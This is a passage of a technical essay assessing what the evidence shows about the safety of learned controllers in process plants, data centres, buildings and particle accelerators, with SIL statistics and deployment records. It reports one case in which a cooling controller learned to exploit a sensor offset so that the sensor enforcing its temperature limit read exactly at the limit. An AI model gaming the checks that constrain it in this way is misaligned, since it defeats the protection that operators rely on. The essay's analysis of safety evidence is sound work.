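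Butler and Finelli had already explained that a probability still makes sense because, although a program gives either a right or a wrong answer to each input, the plant supplies the inputs unpredictably, so the errors arrive unpredictably too. Engineers need a number for every layer in a risk table, and the risk remains even if they refuse to estimate it. Khlaaf's objection is stronger as a warning about method, because engineers can't tell from a measured rate which condition to fix.

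Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that reviews and proofs aim to remove every fault, so they support a belief that the software is perfect, not a belief that it fails once in 10,000 demands. Such process evidence works for a shutdown program, which may well have no dangerous faults, but not for a large network that is known to make errors, however careful its developers were. Morikawa and Matsubara similarly note that a network's outputs can be wrong even if its developers followed a reliable process throughout design and implementation.

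Some of the process evidence still applies. It covers the conventional software around the network, and it may be possible to claim that a small network is perfect if a verifier can check it completely. Careful labelling and data collection probably also reduce errors, but nobody yet has the records to say by how much. These measures are therefore good reasons to expect a better test result, but they can't replace the test.

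### Which integrity levels the evidence can support

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object when others credit them with a fixed limit, such as a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0001. The limit depends on the system and the money available for testing. The rest of this section is therefore a judgement about learned components as they are now.

SIL 1 is achievable for a function that acts on demand. The highest probability of failure on demand (PFD) it allows is 0.1, which takes 30 tests without a failure to show, so several hundred staged tests of a frozen camera network leave a comfortable margin. SIL 2 begins at 0.01, which takes 300 tests and is still feasible. It is harder to show that the tests represent real service. A 5 per cent chance that they missed a condition in which the camera fails one time in ten adds 0.005 to the PFD, half the SIL 2 limit. A narrow task in a controlled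 space, such as one robot cell with fixed lighting, might meet SIL 2, but a camera covering an open yard probably would not.

SIL 3 requires a PFD below 0.001. A team could run the 3,000 tests, but even if the tests were otherwise perfect, the same doubt about missed conditions would have to be below 1 per cent. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong. Present evidence does not support SIL 3 for a large network acting alone, let alone SIL 4. A pair of channels can reach these levels, with much of the safety argument based on the simple one.

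On the hourly scale, even SIL 1 requires 34 failure-free years of operation, which a large fleet running one frozen version could accumulate but a single plant could not. The same fleet would need ten times as long for SIL 2 and a hundred times as long for SIL 3. Besides a low failure rate, a SIL requires development methods that the standards have not yet settled for learned software.

The controller on the separator tank needs no SIL, because the shutdown and the relief valve provide the protection. The only assumption about the controller in the risk table is that it wrongly closes the gas valve at most once a year. Three years without a wrong closure on one tank could show this, as could 11 days on 100 identical tanks. But if the owner retrains the controller every month, a month without a wrong closure on one tank can rule out only rates above 36 a year. The owner then has to keep each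 version in service for longer, share it with other plants, or design the protection for far more than one demand a year.

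## What have plants run by learned controllers shown?

The longest published record comes from one distillation column in Japan, where a learned controller has moved two valves for more than four years. Most other accounts cover only months. Nearly all come from companies that built, sold or bought the controller and so have an interest in a good result.

### The column at Yokkaichi

The column purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber at a plant in Yokkaichi that JSR owned until 2022 and ENEOS Materials now owns. Conventional control ran much of the process, but operators still adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow could upset the balance.

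Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, trained a reinforcement-learning policy on a simulator of the plant. Engineers checked the policy's output against past and live data. For six months, operators then read its recommendations and typed in the valve settings they accepted, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article produced with Yokogawa's support. The policy began moving the valves itself only after that period.

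The first trial of direct control ran for 35 days in January and February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reports that people essentially only had to monitor the controller. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, later said that nobody took over manually and that every product met its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were evidently told to leave it running, since nobody took over.

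Fixed rules limited what the policy could do, and it worked within 5 per cent either side of the target level. The plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off. Sakura said a key principle was that the AI was "never the only safety barrier". Switching the policy off is a weaker fallback than it sounds, because conventional control had never managed these two valves well. Operators would presumably go back to adjusting them by hand, after four years with little practice.

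Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing, and that the controller had cut steam use by 40 per cent compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may not be all the steam the column uses. The two companies measured the saving themselves. In 2026 Sakura said that the controller had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without model-related problems.

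It is less clear how long any one version has run. Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that the same model could stay in use after a maintenance shutdown in which the plant was modified. In the project history published with the staff interviews, it says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. These may be different shutdowns, but the four years and the original trial cover at least two versions. The staff were also building another version and planned to go back to the current one if the new one failed.

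### Google's data centres

Data centres were an easier place to start because a cooling failure mostly harms servers and the services they run. Google began in 2016 with a system that recommended settings to operators, who found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly in several data centres.

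Every five minutes, Google's cloud-based neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions it was unsure about and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, and operators could return to the conventional rules at any time. Google also kept the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and accepted that this would reduce the savings.

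Gamble and Gao, who worked on the project, report that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12 per cent below its historical level at launch and about 30 per cent below it nine months later. This comparison can't separate the controller's effect from other changes at the sites. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that an earlier figure, a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy from the 2016 recommendations, was criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

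Reviewers disagree on what kind of controller it was. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) calls it reinforcement learning, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. The label matters little for safety, because the networks learned their predictions from data either way.

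Google took more risk in a separate test by letting a controller with little prior knowledge learn on a live server floor. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) report that it regulated temperature and airflow safely after a few hours of exploration. The policy at Yokkaichi explored on a simulator instead.

### Two buildings with a proper comparison

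*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented test. Researchers from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane ran it in 2021 on the chilled-water plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. The learned controller could change 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. It alternated daily with Trane's conventional controller for three months at each site, and the researchers compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load.

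The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy than Trane's conventional controller at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so the savings compared with an average plant might be larger. The companies measured their own product, but this is the only deployment covered here in which a conventional controller ran on the same equipment over the same months.

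It also had the least cautious learning scheme. The team retrained the networks every day and had the controller try actions with uncertain results on 5 per cent of its decisions. It made a decision every five minutes, so it ran about 14 experiments in a day of control. A bad experiment might make some rooms too warm, but on a pressurised separator it might trip the plant.

The controller had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Conventional code could guarantee compliance with the first group. For the second, a learned model predicted the readings, and the controller discarded any action that seemed likely to break a limit. This is in effect an unverified safety filter, and it sometimes failed. Luo and colleagues report that the controller met these limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Some limits were so tight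 that both controllers broke them.

Control returned automatically to the conventional rules if the learned controller broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. Trane and the developers could also switch the learned controller off, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand. Both safeguards were in use during the test, but the paper does not report how often either was used.

Protection may not stay independent if a controller can learn the errors of the sensor that enforces a limit. In a test by Luo and colleagues, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, which the team used to check a 45°F upper limit. The controller learned the difference and set the chiller to 47°F, so that the main sensor showed exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues describe this as correcting for miscalibration, and it saved energy. But if the chiller's sensor was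 the accurate one, the water was 2°F too warm and the controller had learned to use the main sensor's error. The same behaviour on a pressure limit would be dangerous.

### The Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa (2025) has since announced that several coordinated learning agents now directly control a more hazardous process, the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit uses liquid amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. These gases usually include hydrogen sulphide, which is highly toxic.

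As at Yokkaichi, Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator and connected them to the existing control system to use the plant's existing safety functions. It introduced them in three phases, one part of the unit at a time. In initial results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power, and operators intervened manually far less often. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

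The announcement does not list the valves or targets the agents can change, their limits, the hours the agents have run or the baseline for the savings. It shows that a large operator was willing to try learned control on a hazardous unit, but it gives very little evidence about how safe that control is.

Most of the other published cases involve cooling. They include telecommunications sites run by the Canadian company TELUS, a commercial building in northern Europe, and a production data centre where a 2025 study reported energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

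### Language-model agents with write access

Process companies have been slower to give language models control of equipment. In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) considers it unacceptable to deploy the models directly in safety-critical settings because their output varies, they can invent facts and they lack a built-in understanding of physics. Liu and colleagues' agents wrote control programs for demonstrations rather than production plants.

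Dow tried a much more modest use, an AI adviser that answers questions about a conventional control application. Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* reports mixed results, because Dow's specialists felt the adviser added little insight. Ashcraft, who described the trial, also said that an operator who sees something they can't explain must turn the system off. By that rule, the Yokkaichi operators should have stopped the controller instead of phoning.

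The clearest case of agents that can write to real equipment comes from particle accelerators. Hellert, Martino and colleagues, in *Status of Osprey*, describe a framework that they and their partners have installed at seven US Department of Energy facilities. An operator types a request, and the agent finds the relevant controls and writes a script. The script then has to pass four steps:

1. Software scans the code for risky patterns.
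2. The operator approves, changes or rejects the proposed action.
3. Conventional code refuses any control that isn't on a permitted list and any value outside the range in the facility's safety database.
4. The script runs in an isolated container with a restricted connection to the machine.

At the Advanced Light Source in California, one request to an agent led to a complete magnet measurement. Preparing it took roughly a hundredth of the effort an expert needs to write the script by hand. At the LCLS X-ray laser, an agent set up an optimisation routine that "substantially improved" the intensity of the pulses. At Fermilab, an agent that only read data found that an old explanation of a fault did not match the machine's present configuration.

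Hellert and colleagues built the system and chose the examples. They do not report how many writes the agents proposed, how many the operators rejected or how many the range check caught. Those counts would show whether the operators were finding errors or just clicking "approve". Facilities can also swap the agent or the model behind it, so a long record at one site might cover many different controllers.

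### How ready are general-purpose robot models?

Robot foundation models are large networks trained to control many kinds of robot on many tasks. Their developers hope factories will be able to instruct robots in words instead of programming them. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 of these models against 149 criteria for industrial use, covering needs such as safety, reliability, speed and cost. Kube and Hadwiger work at Siemens, which sells factory automation.

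A language model, GPT-5.1, assessed each paper against one criterion at a time, for a total of 48,276 decisions. The highest-scoring robot model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12 per cent of the criteria. It met one of the 18 safety and compliance criteria, a score of 0.06. The best safety score was 0.22, or four of the 18, for Sirius-Fleet, which tries to predict anomalies and brings in a person to help.

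Only 11 of the 324 models met any safety criterion, and the average model met 0.3 per cent of the criteria. About 81 per cent of the papers contained something relevant to reacting safely in real time, but only one model met that criterion.

Kube and colleagues compared the language model's judgements with an expert's on three papers. The model marked 1.9 per cent of the unmet criteria as met, and missed 22.6 per cent of the criteria that were met. If it missed safety criteria at the same rate across all 324 papers, the true average would still be only about 0.4 per cent.

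The low scores partly reflect what researchers choose to write about, because the survey counts a criterion as unmet unless the paper clearly supports it. Some criteria concern the surrounding safety equipment and documentation, which a research paper may leave out. A factory could run a low-scoring model safely in a fenced cell with a conventional stop. The survey is good evidence that these models come with almost no documented safety provisions, so a factory has to supply nearly all of them.

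### Which views do the deployments follow?

| Deployment | Conventional protection | Check on commands | Role of operators | Smaller task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | Existing interlocks and safety systems | Rule-based limits | Could stop the controller | Two valves |
| Google data centres | Local control system with its own limits | One check in the cloud, one on site | Could leave AI control at any time | Narrowed operating range |
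| Two buildings | Building system's own safety checks | Fixed limits, plus a learned prediction | Switched AI control on, and could switch it off | Fixed rules chose how many chillers ran |
| Fadhili gas plant | Existing safety functions | Not stated | Intervened less than before | Introduced in three phases |
| Accelerators | Not described | Permitted controls and ranges | Approved every write | Access rights differed by user |

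Each of these sites combines several views. The two chemical and gas plants rely on conventional protection, as the process engineers recommend, and the learned controller at Yokkaichi also has a very small task. The accelerators depend mainly on operators. No account reports an owner claiming safety credit for a learned component.

None of the deployments used a safety-rated learned component, so they provide little evidence for or against such components. They also do not test verified filters, because all the command checks described are fixed limits or learned predictions, and none comes with a proof that the plant stays in a safe set. The record is most useful to an owner who wants to copy Yokkaichi, where a learned controller ran a few valves, with working safety systems in place, after months of human approval.

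### What the operating time could prove

Learned controllers have run for about 44,000 hours, or five years, at the plants where their running time is known. Four years at Yokkaichi account for about 35,000 of those hours, ignoring shutdowns, and nine months at one Google data centre account for 6,600. The two buildings account for about 2,200, since the learned controller ran only every other day. The total excludes Google's other sites, Fadhili and the accelerators because nobody has published their hours.

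If one unchanged controller had run for all that time without a dangerous failure, the rule of three would support a rate below one dangerous failure in about 14,600 hours, or 20 months. Demonstrating SIL 1 on the hourly scale would take about seven times as many hours without one. The hours actually come from at least four different controllers on different equipment, so the total overstates the evidence for any one of them.

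| Record | Longest run of one version | Bound if it was failure-free |
|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | At most about 4 years | 1 failure in 16 months |
| Google data centre | At most 9 months | 1 failure in 3 months |
| Either building | 1 day, because of daily retraining | 1 failure in 8 hours |

The Yokkaichi figure corresponds to fewer than 0.75 failures a year, and the risk table for the separator tank assumes at most one wrong valve closure a year. A record of this length could still support that assumption for a similar controller on a similar plant, with conventional protection behind it.

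However, "no model-related problems" is a weaker statement than "no demands on the safety system". If a level sensor drifted, the controller followed it and a trip stopped the column, the staff might reasonably record a sensor fault, but an analyst would need to count the trip as a demand. The controller also had to handle seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and daily changes in the feed, but no account gives the number of serious upsets it met. If there were few, the four years show little about how it would respond to a rare emergency.

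### What is missing from the record

None of these sites has published a full count of trips, overrides and near misses. The 35-day trial at Yokkaichi had no takeovers, but we don't know how often operators have switched the controller off since. For Fadhili, we have only a reported "significant decrease" in manual interventions.

Companies also choose which projects to announce. Suppose that 20 plants install controllers that each cause a dangerous event every two years on average. About 12 of them will have no such event in the first year. If only those 12 publish, readers will see 12 years of operation without a dangerous event and calculate a rate below one event in four years, which is half the true rate. Dow's trial is a rare published example of lukewarm results, but it tested an adviser that did not control the plant.

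Owners also choose the process. ENEOS Materials looked for one with a clear objective, useful data and frequent manual adjustments. That is sensible, but owners of less suitable processes can't judge from success there what to expect.

The other gap is the lack of comparisons with conventional control. The test in the two buildings included a conventional controller but mainly measured energy. Nobody has compared the number of trips on similar units with and without a learned controller, or even published the count for one unit before and after it switched to one. It is therefore unknown whether these controllers place more or fewer demands on the protection system than the operators and control loops they replaced.

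To settle these questions, operators would have to publish:

- the hours that each version ran, with the dates of every retraining
- every demand on a safety function, whatever the staff decided was the cause
- every override, rejected command and return to the fallback, with the reason
- near misses, such as high alarms and readings that passed a limit without a trip
- the upsets, start-ups and instrument failures that occurred while the controller was running
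- the same counts for the years before installation, or for a similar unit without a learned controller
- the projects they abandoned, and why

Much of this probably exists already. The equipment for the Yokkaichi trial included software that saves process data automatically, and most plants keep alarm and trip logs for their own use. The first two items alone would show whether the four years of operation for that column support a rate below one a year.
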